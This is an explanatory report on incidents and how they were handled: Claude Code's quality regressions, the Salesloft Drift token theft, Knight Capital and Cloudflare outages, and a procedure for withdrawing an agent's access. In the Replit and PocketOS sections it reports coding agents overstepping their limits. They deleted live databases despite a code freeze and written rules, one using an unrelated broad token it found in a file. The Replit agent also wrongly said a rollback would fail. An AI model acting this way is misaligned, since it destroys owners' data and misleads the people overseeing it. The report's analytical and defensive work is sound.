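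Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, so the company made it the default and told users in an on-screen message. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic later called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff". The default is now high effort, or an even higher level for Opus 4.7.

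The overlapping dates made these changes look like a single decline. A programmer who kept the default effort and never took long breaks would have seen worse results from 4 March to 7 April. A colleague who chose high effort but left sessions open over lunch would have noticed nothing until 26 March, and the return to high effort on 7 April would not have helped him. Their combined complaints would look like one problem that began in early March and continued after the supposed fix on 7 April. Between 10 and 16 April none of the three changes was active for users with the updated program, so complaints about that week's work need another explanation.

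### The bug that staff could not reproduce

Claude Code sends the conversation back to the model on every turn, including the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic temporarily stores a processed copy, called a cache, so it doesn't have to process the same text again. After an hour without activity, the copy is gone, and the next message is slow and expensive. Anthropic's engineers decided to reduce that cost by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back.

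The bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. If Claude had decided not to rename a function because a payment program depended on it, that reasoning would be gone a few turns later, and Claude might rename the function after all. Anthropic reports that users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Each deletion also changed the stored text, so the cache no longer matched and Anthropic had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users ran through their usage limits faster than expected, which had looked like a separate problem.

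Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One was a server-side test of message queuing that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Staff could therefore miss the bug even when they tested the public version. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test also missed it. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

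To test the complaint fairly, Anthropic's staff had to use the public version with the internal experiments turned off, in a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Tests in new sessions would always miss the bug. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

The company also later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, and the people who chose what to show the model already knew where it was, so the result is weak evidence of how many new bugs the reviewer would catch.

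### Removing the prompt one line at a time

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot. Before its release, Anthropic wrote an instruction for Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation. In one evaluation, the length instruction lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

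The report does not name the evaluation, give its size, or specify whether the 3% drop is in percentage points. A drop on one test out of many can be due to chance, though this is less likely when two models show the same drop. Deleting a sentence also takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence before acting.

Narrow tests can easily miss an effect this small. A tester would need about 2,900 tasks with the instruction and another 2,900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%. Running the same tasks both ways reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks then matter less.

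Removing one line at a time can also miss an effect that several lines produce together, just as correcting a single step can miss a failure with two causes. Anthropic attributes the loss in quality to the length instruction "in combination with other prompt changes". An engineer who suspects such a combination can delete all the lines about length, check whether quality recovers, then put them back one at a time.

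InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who reported that some instructions to be brief remained after the reversal. He wrote a script to counteract five bad habits that he blamed partly on the prompt, and his results improved. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script changed too many things at once to show that brevity was the cause.

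### Splitting failures before blaming the model

All six faults were easier to see in one group of requests than in the average across all requests. Suppose 800 of 100,000 requests go to the wrong server, and users complain about 5% of those and 1% of the rest. The misrouted requests raise the overall complaint rate only from 1% to 1.03%, which nobody would notice. An investigator who separates the two groups sees 5% against 1%.

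| Split by | Useful comparison | Fault it could have isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Short requests on long-request servers and on ordinary ones | Routing error |
| Hardware | The same model on TPUs and on other chips | Corrupted output, compiler fault |
| Version and settings | Medium and high effort on the same day | Lower default effort |
| Session age | Sessions with and without an hour's break | Repeated clearing of reasoning |
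| Date | Opus 4.6 just before and just after 16 April | Instruction to write less |

The groups may differ for other reasons. People who take long breaks may have longer and harder projects, so their sessions might have gone worse even before 26 March. The investigator should check whether the gap between the two kinds of session widened after that date.

Comparing dates alone would also have been misleading for 16 April, because a new model and a new instruction were introduced together that day. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing business AI systems, rates changing the model and prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of change and recommends testing each separately first. Opus 4.6 allows a cleaner comparison because the model stayed the same while its instructions changed.

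If no split explains the decline, the investigator can give the same tasks to the model through the API, without Claude Code. If the answers are still poor, the model or its servers are a more likely cause. She should not rely on asking the model what went wrong. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which covers later complaints about Claude, cites the company founder Drew Breunig, who points out that a model questioned after a bad session nearly always apologises, even if its decision was right.

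Customers can make only some of these comparisons. Anthropic publishes release notes for each version of Claude Code, but customers can't see which server answered their requests. A model's name also doesn't reliably identify the configuration behind an answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) examined 69,600 values of a field that OpenAI provides to identify that configuration. Over two months, none of the six model names checked led to a stable enough configuration, even when the name included a fixed date.

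### Evidence and criticism from outside

Both postmortems are Anthropic's own accounts, and only Anthropic has the logs behind figures such as 0.8% and 16%. The most detailed outside evidence concerns Claude Code in 2026. Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 of her team's sessions. TechRadar reports that a script for catching behaviour such as giving up early went from no detections in early March to about ten a day. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the number of times Claude read code before editing it fell from 6.6 to 2.

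Part of her analysis relied on incomplete records. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the program had stopped storing visible reasoning in its transcripts, so its absence did not mean the model had reasoned less. That objection doesn't apply to the count of code reads. In the same discussion, a commenter called noxa, who claimed to have written the analysis, said the decline occurred with effort set to maximum. If so, the lower default can't explain it, and the clearing bug arrived too late to explain a change in early March. Either something else about her team's work had changed, or the postmortem left out a cause.

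Few users could repeat her analysis, because Claude Code deletes old session logs by default. The commenter noxa gave the limit as 20 days. With that limit, a user who became suspicious on 7 April would have had logs only from 18 March onwards, and none from before the effort change to compare them with.

Other figures are weaker. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The difference is tiny, and the tests compared models, not versions of Claude Code. The article also cites the head of TrustedSec, another security company, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but it does not explain how they calculated it.

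Independent monitoring could provide better evidence. After the 2025 postmortem, the group MarginLab set up a daily coding test of Claude Code, described in FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Other systems monitor models through their APIs. The one described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) regularly sends a model the same 800 short requests and tests whether the pattern of answers has changed. It flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

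Such a system would still have missed much of what happened to Claude. At a rate of 0.8%, only about six of the 800 requests would have gone to the wrong server. The 2026 changes did not affect the API, so only a test of Claude Code itself could have found them. A tester would also have needed to leave a session idle for an hour to trigger the clearing bug.

Critics also objected to how Anthropic communicated. Nolan writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre told LeadDev that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic acknowledged to Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes. Its own account does show that it lowered the default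 effort partly because of speed and users' limits, knowing that answers would be slightly worse.

The April postmortem also states that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models. In June the company released Claude Fable 5 with hidden measures that made it less effective at some AI development work. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made the limits visible by 11 June. This doesn't contradict the causes given in April, but anyone investigating worse answers now has to consider deliberate limits as well as bugs, and ask the provider which limits applied to the failed requests.

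## Withdrawing an agent's access: Salesloft Drift and Replit

Anthropic's engineers ended each fault in Claude by changing software they controlled. Withdrawing an agent's access can be harder, because another company may store the agent's credentials and a thief may have copied them. In August 2025, attackers used credentials stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent, to copy data from hundreds of companies. A month earlier, Replit's coding agent had deleted a user's live database without any theft of credentials.

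### Tokens, apps and secrets

Many agents connect to outside services through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access without giving it a password. When an administrator connects a chat agent to Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records, she logs in and approves the connection. Salesforce then issues two tokens to the company that runs the agent. The access token lets the agent reach the data, usually for minutes or hours. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the agent uses it to get a new access token when the old one expires, so it can work overnight with nobody logged in.

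A thief who copies both tokens can often do the same, so the administrator has to cancel both. If she cancels only the access token, the thief can use the refresh token to get another. If she cancels only the refresh token, a two-hour access token may keep working until it expires.

Other connections use an API key, a long code that the customer creates in one service and pastes into the agent's settings. A key often has no expiry date, and the agent's maker usually can't cancel it, because another company issued it.

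People may describe any of the following three actions as disconnecting an agent, but each leaves something behind.

| Action | What it stops | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the app | The agent's program, or its place in the customer's settings | Tokens that still work for anyone who copied them |
| Revoke its tokens and keys | Requests that use those credentials | Copies of the data, with any passwords in it |
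| Change the secrets it could read | Use of the copied passwords | The agent's own access, if its tokens still work |

Suppose the online shop's chat agent can read support tickets, and a developer once pasted the order database's password into a ticket. If a thief has used the agent's token to copy the tickets, revoking the token stops him from copying more, but he can still open the order database until someone changes its password. Whatfix's *Customer Security Notification*, written after the software company lost data through Drift, accordingly lists revoking tokens, removing the app, and reviewing and replacing other keys as separate steps.

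### How stolen Drift tokens opened Salesforce

Drift answers visitors' questions on company websites. It belongs to Salesloft, which also sells a separate platform for sales teams. Customers who connected Drift to Salesforce probably saw it as an approved Salesforce app, according to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025). But Salesloft kept the tokens that gave Drift access to their Salesforce data in its own Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, so anyone who broke into that account could get into the data too.

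Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it kept its code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then reached Drift's AWS account and took the tokens. According to SpecterOps, the two accounts were connected because Salesloft kept secrets for AWS in GitHub. In early September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub or why it stored the tokens where it did.

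The attackers sent requests straight to Salesforce from their own scripts, and Salesforce accepted them because the tokens were valid. They didn't need to trick Drift's model, and switching off the chatbot would not have stopped those requests.

The theft lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers first counted each company's accounts, users and support cases, then exported large amounts of data. Afterwards they searched this data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues think the main purpose of the theft was to get these credentials.

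The exact number of victims is unknown. BeyondMachines (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, while Salesforce referred to a small number of customers. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The true number is probably between 22 and Google's figure, since Google's figure may include organisations that lost nothing and the 22 exclude any victims that did not disclose it publicly.

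### What the logs preserved

After exporting data, the attackers deleted the export jobs from Salesforce, but Larsen and colleagues found that this did not affect the logs. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, used the remaining records to reconstruct the theft of data from its own Salesforce account almost to the second (Cloudflare, 2025).

| Time (UTC) | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
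| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in with a stolen Drift credential and listed the kinds of data available |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Examined the structure of support cases and retrieved a first batch |
| 14 August | Counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handle cases, and looked up Salesforce's limits on requests |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | Exported the text of the cases |
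| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job |

The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. An access token that expired after 15 minutes would have lasted long enough, so short-lived tokens alone would not have prevented this theft. An alert on 12 August would have given Cloudflare more than four days to revoke the token before the main export.

Such an alert was possible in principle. Salesloft published a list of the internet addresses Drift uses and advised customers to treat a successful Drift login from any other address as suspicious. A company could also have Salesforce refuse such logins. Cloudflare now recommends address restrictions for connections between companies. These restrictions would not stop an attacker who sent requests through Drift's own servers, but the addresses Cloudflare recorded belonged to rented servers elsewhere.

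Not every customer could reconstruct as much. Larsen and colleagues recommend checking the Drift app's logins and the log entries that record queries. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds Salesforce's login history, audit trails, API logs and, "if enabled", Event Monitoring, a more detailed log. A customer that had not enabled Event Monitoring might be able to tell that an intruder had logged in but not which records the intruder took.

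### From one connection's tokens to the whole product

Salesloft, Salesforce and Google cut off more of the system as they learned more. The dates for the Salesforce connections come from Google's report and Salesforce's *Security Advisories*.

| Cut | What it stopped | What kept working | When service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August: Drift's Salesforce tokens | Access to Salesforce with the stolen tokens | The chatbot, Drift's other connections and the Salesloft platform | As soon as an administrator reconnected Drift |
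| 27 August: Drift's connection to Salesforce | All exchange of data between Drift and Salesforce, including new connections | The chatbot and the Salesloft platform | Still off on 7 September, "until further notice" |
| 28 August: all Salesloft connections to Salesforce | Exchange of sales records between the two companies' products | Calls, emails, meetings and Salesloft's AI agents, using older data | 7 September, except for Drift |
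| 5 September: Drift itself | The chatbot on customers' websites and all other Drift features | The Salesloft platform | Chat and reporting on 16 September, other connections gradually |

The first disconnection disrupted customers the least. Salesloft announced it on the day it detected the problem, and told administrators to disconnect Drift, log in to Salesforce again and approve a new connection. This gave Drift new tokens before anyone had established how the attackers got the old ones. According to Mandiant's final summary, the intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. None of the companies' accounts reports a theft of the new tokens, and the summary does not specify what the attackers could still do in late August. Even so, an operator should find out how a token leaked before issuing a replacement.

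The first disconnection also covered too few connections. Salesloft at first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. It then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

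On the same day, Salesforce disconnected every Salesloft product. Salesloft objected that it had no evidence of malicious activity in its main platform. Mandiant later confirmed that the platform was technically separate from Drift and found only limited reconnaissance there. The precaution was broader than necessary in hindsight, but it was reasonable because on 28 August nobody had verified the separation and the known scope of the theft had just grown.

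During those ten days, Salesloft stopped recording customers' sales activity in Salesforce, automatic rules that depended on Salesforce records stopped running, and deal forecasts became inaccessible or out of date. Customers could still import contacts from a file and telephone them. Salesloft's AI agents for researching companies and personalising emails kept working, but they used Salesforce records from before the disconnection. If a salesperson marked a customer as "do not contact" in Salesforce on 1 September, Salesloft's agents would not have received the change. Records in the two systems had also changed separately, so Salesloft's staff had to help reconcile them before restoring a customer's connection.

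The last disconnection took Drift offline for 11 days. Companies lost the chatbot that answered their website visitors, but Salesloft could rebuild Drift's security without customers sending it new data. It replaced passwords and tokens, improved its logging and reduced permissions. Just before a weekend in mid-September, Salesloft's *Important Update Regarding Drift Security* (2025) warned customers that systems the company was switching on for tests might send them automatic messages. A customer who took Drift's silence to mean it was disconnected could have mistaken those messages for an attack.

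Salesloft cancelled all the affected OAuth tokens centrally by changing the keys Drift uses to identify itself to other services. It could not do this for connections that used API keys, so it asked customers to revoke the key in each connected service. At first it advised them to reconnect Drift with a new key straight away. By September it advised them only to revoke the old key, which fits the later view that Drift itself was not yet safe to reconnect.

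### Copied passwords after the tokens stopped working

None of these disconnections could recover the stolen data. When Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, the attackers had already had Cloudflare's support cases for three days. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on 23 August. Workday, another customer, also learned of it that day, then disconnected the app, invalidated its tokens and began removing related connections.

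Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account in Salesforce, revoked its client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions. It then disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce and reconnected them one at a time with new secrets, which it now changes weekly. Its staff also searched the stolen text for anything that looked like a Cloudflare credential, by matching known patterns and measuring how random each string of characters was. They found 104 API tokens that customers had pasted into support cases. Cloudflare replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

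That search could protect only the credentials Cloudflare had issued. Customers had to change any others themselves, such as a password they had pasted in for their own database. Cloudflare formally notified the affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export. An earlier general warning might have let some of them act sooner, but Cloudflare had known about the theft for only ten of those days and needed time to work out whose data was involved.

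The attackers may have used such secrets in a second incident soon afterwards. Gainsight, which sells software that helps companies keep their business customers, acknowledged on 3 September that it was a victim of the Drift theft. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, says Salesforce contacted the company on 19 November about requests that used tokens issued to Gainsight's connector but came from outside Gainsight's systems. Unit 42 reports that the criminal group ShinyHunters claims to have broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift attack and reached 285 more Salesforce accounts.

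The claim is plausible, but it comes only from the attackers, who have reasons to exaggerate because they want to extort companies. Mandiant found no evidence of an active intruder in Gainsight's logs, according to a summary Gainsight published, but a thief who used a copied token directly against Salesforce might leave no trace there. No later incident can therefore be reliably attributed to secrets stolen through Drift. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, sensibly told firms to change any secrets stored in Salesforce fields that Gainsight could read, without waiting for proof.

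An incident in April 2026 shows more clearly how access can outlast an apparent clean-up, because blocking an intruder does not disable tokens already stolen. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites, traced a break-in to Context.ai, an AI tool that one of its employees used. The attackers took over the employee's Google account, then reached settings where some Vercel customers kept passwords and keys. According to a timeline by the security company Securonix (2026), Context.ai had blocked an intruder from its AWS systems in March but had not yet discovered that OAuth tokens were compromised.

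Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, would not remove the risk, because the stolen passwords could still give access to other systems. It told them to change the secrets before deleting anything. This order also lets owners check which secrets a project held, which they can no longer do once it is deleted.

### Replit's agent and the live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with Replit's coding agent. During that time, the agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change.

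The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, would not work. In a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, attributes the error partly to the agent's lack of access to that documentation. An owner who had believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand and overwritten the copy that could have restored it.

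On 20 July Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production databases. A production database holds the live data, and a development database is a copy or substitute for trying out changes. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing the code. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

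A coding agent loses little of its usefulness when it is kept separate from the live system. Suppose the shop's developer wants the refund software to record a reason for each refund. The agent can add a field to the development database, rewrite the code and test it on a hundred invented orders. If it deletes that database by mistake, the developer can replace it in perhaps an hour. When the tests pass, she releases the change to the live system using a credential the agent doesn't have.

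With separation, the agent can no longer investigate or repair live records. If order 4471 has a problem that no invented order reproduces, the developer has to examine the order herself or give the agent a copy with the customer's details removed. Separation also doesn't make a bad change safe to release. If the agent writes a script that deletes an old field the payment program still needs, the script will delete that field from the live database when the developer runs it there. Someone should check such scripts and back up the database just before the release.

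An agent whose job is to change live data can't work under this restriction. The shop's refund agent has to make real payments, so the shop can only limit which payments the agent's token permits and how large they may be.

### A token that crossed from staging to live data

Masad wrote that separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". A deletion at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, shows that this holds only if the agent has no credential for the live side. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, the hosting company, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

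The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the system, when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account. The agent sent a single delete request, which Railway carried out immediately. This deleted the live database, which was stored on the volume, and its ordinary backups.

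PocketOS therefore had a separate staging environment, and the agent was working in it. The table compares this barrier with the others that might have prevented the loss.

| Barrier | Position on 24 April | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules against destructive commands | In place | None, because the agent did not follow them |
| Separate staging environment | In place | None, because the token also worked on live data |
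| Token limited to staging | Offered by Railway, according to Abdelwahab, but not used | Railway would have refused the request |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | In Railway's dashboard, but not for requests sent by programs | Crane could have cancelled the deletion |
| Ordinary volume backups | In place | None at the time, because the same request removed them from view |
| Railway's own off-site copies | In place | Railway recovered the data from them |

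Crane and Railway disagree about the third row. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every one was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace, and a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's design did not make the choice obvious and that the broadest token was the easiest to create. Both may be partly right. A token for the staging environment would have protected the live database, but none of the three types could be limited to changing web addresses. Only Railway's OAuth connections for outside apps offered permissions that detailed.

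Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so one credential could destroy both the data and the backups. Crane restored a backup from three months before and spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

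Railway did recover the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as fires. The agent's token couldn't delete the off-site copies. Crane couldn't have known that they would help him, so when planning, a customer should rely only on copies it can restore itself. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to the backups.

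The delay does not protect against commands that delete data inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer who had deleted tables this way asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The respondent called the two cases very different because Railway's safeguard applies to deleting the volume, which was still intact here. Railway also offers a continuous archive in separate storage, from which customers can restore a database to a chosen moment, but they have to switch it on beforehand.

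An operator can test whether an agent is separated from live data by searching every file the agent can read for tokens and passwords, then trying a harmless read of the live database with each one. If any attempt succeeds, the agent has access to live data, whatever its instructions or the name of its environment. The operator should test the backups the same way. Crane knew which task he had given each token to, but the agent could use any token it found.

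### An order for withdrawing access

The following order suits an agent whose credentials may have leaked or that has begun to do damage.

1. Save the evidence. Copy the agent's traces, the login and query logs of each connected service, and the list of the agent's connections and permissions, because some of these may disappear once the connection is gone. After a deletion, copy the surviving backups before restoring any of them, since restoring an old backup on Railway removes the newer ones. If data is leaving at that moment, revoke first. Cloudflare's attackers needed less than four minutes, so it is safer to send logs continuously to storage that the agent cannot reach.

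2. Stop the agent from starting new work, and tell administrators not to reconnect it. Decide what will replace it and mark any data that will go out of date. The shop might show a contact form in place of its chatbot and warn staff that customer records stopped updating at 10:00.

3. Revoke every credential that the agent holds. This includes access tokens, refresh tokens, API keys, its own user account in each service and any token it obtained for another agent. The Drift theft spread beyond Salesforce, so the operator should cover all the connections and not only the one where she noticed the problem. She may need each service to revoke its own keys, and should have a contact there before an incident.

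4. Confirm that the old credentials no longer work. Send a harmless read request with the old access token, then try to exchange the old refresh token for a new one. Both attempts should fail, and the service's log should record two refusals. Send them from an address that the service normally accepts, because otherwise an address filter may refuse them while the token is still valid. Some services accept an access token until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it, so repeat the test after its normal lifetime. A customer who doesn't hold the tokens, as with Drift, can check the service's list of active connections and search its log for successful requests made after the revocation.

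5. Change the secrets that the agent could read, starting with those that open the most valuable systems. Search the text that it had access to for passwords and keys, and treat them as stolen even if the log doesn't show that anyone copied them. Warn customers and suppliers at once if their own secrets may be in that text, because only they can replace them. Then repeat the test in step 4 on the old secrets.

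6. Delete the app and its leftover software. By this stage the operator no longer needs its settings to find connections or secrets. Browser extensions and saved login sessions need checking separately, as Cloudflare did.

7. Reconnect only after someone has found out how the credentials leaked or why the agent could do the damage. Issue new credentials with fewer permissions, limit the addresses they work from, and keep the backups under a credential that the agent never sees. Restore one connection at a time and compare the records on both sides before the agent acts on them again. If a stranger's request then appears in the log, the operator will know which connection to cut.

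## When switching off a part breaks the whole: Knight Capital and Cloudflare

Cutting off a component can break the software that relied on it, even when nobody has stolen anything. This happened at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, in 2012 and at Cloudflare in 2025. Neither system was an AI agent, but both acted quickly without anyone approving each action. The primary records of both incidents show in unusual detail how the disconnection went wrong.

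### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The facts of the first case come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, if anyone activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

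In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked. The gradual installation did not reveal the mistake, probably because no orders for the programme went to the market before 1 August.

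When the market opened that day, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. While trying to fix this, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so flagged orders activated it there as well.

| Code in use | Flag on the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Old | No | Power Peg stayed off, as it had for years |
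| New | Yes | Seven servers handled the orders correctly |
| Old | Yes | The eighth server, and later the other seven, sent orders without end |

Going back to the previous version failed here because flagged orders kept arriving, though it is a sensible response to a fault that appears after an update. The old code had been harmless only while no order carried the flag, so Knight also needed to block the flagged orders. The new code had been masking the fault in Power Peg, much as Anthropic's workaround masked a fault in choosing tokens.

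In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others short. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC does not say when staff removed the new code, so it is unclear how much removing it added to the loss.

Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares also piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, which was not connected to anything that could stop the router.

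The SEC found that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have been a big decision, since it normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. A technician is unlikely to make that decision alone in the first few minutes unless someone has agreed the conditions beforehand. The SEC also suggested a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Similarly, the online shop could block its payment tool as soon as it has paid out more refunds than the fraud check has allowed.

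In the SEC's announcement of Knight's $12 million penalty, enforcement official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned (SEC, 2013). They should also ask what would happen if each component were removed, because Knight's seven good servers malfunctioned only after the staff intervened.

### The kill switch at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's firewall inspects requests to its customers' websites and blocks attacks. In early December 2025, a serious flaw became public in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare wanted its firewall to examine up to 1 megabyte of each request, instead of 128 kilobytes, so that it could protect more of the affected sites. Cloudflare (2025) explains how this led to an outage on 5 December:

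1. Engineers began introducing the larger size gradually. They noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle it.
2. They decided to turn the tool off, because nobody needed it at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic. They used a kill switch that had worked in earlier incidents, and they followed the written procedure.
3. The test rules were in a separate set, which a rule in the main set ran through an action called "execute". The kill switch made the firewall skip that rule, as intended. Nobody had used it on an "execute" rule before.
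4. The firewall then gathered the results of all its rules. For an "execute" rule, the code expected to find an object that would hold the results of the second set. The skipped rule had not created one, so the code failed.
5. The server sent the visitor an error instead of the website.

The error affected every website that used both Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules and its older proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and sites. These sites accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

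The engineers were right that customers didn't need the test results, but they missed that the remaining code needed a place where those results would normally be. The refund agent could fail in the same way. If the shop disables the fraud check but the orchestrator still tries to read a risk score after every refund, the orchestrator may crash every time.

### Why the change reached everyone, and why the newer proxy kept working

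Cloudflare released the larger inspection size in stages, but it sent out the kill switch through a system that updates all its servers within seconds. The kill switch went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, when every affected website was already failing. If the engineers had first applied the kill switch to a representative 1% of servers, the same mistake would have affected about 0.28% of traffic.

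The fast system also helped end the outage. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and the reversal reached every server within a minute. The 21 minutes between the declaration and the reversal therefore made up most of the outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), its plan for preventing further outages, acknowledges that security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs.

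Cloudflare had written its newer proxy in Rust, a programming language with strict rules about data types. If a value might be missing, the programmer normally has to specify how to handle that case before the program will run. The older proxy used Lua, which detects a missing value only when the program tries to use it, and the mistake had gone unnoticed there for years.

Cloudflare's newer proxy had returned errors 17 days earlier, on 18 November, even though it was written in a stricter language, Rust. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model's input file lists the traits it considers, normally about 60. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that a change to database permissions put duplicates into the file and pushed it past the limit of 200 traits. The Rust code checked the limit but was written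 to stop completely if the check failed.

Requests that depended on the bot-detection module then failed, as did parts of Cloudflare's storage and login services. Customers who weren't already logged in often couldn't reach the dashboard to change their settings. The older proxy kept running, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors. A substitute value can therefore cause harm if other programs treat it as a real result.

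The fault was hard to diagnose because a new file went out every five minutes, and at first some of the files were good. The network recovered and failed again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped sending out new files and restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

### What Cloudflare has changed

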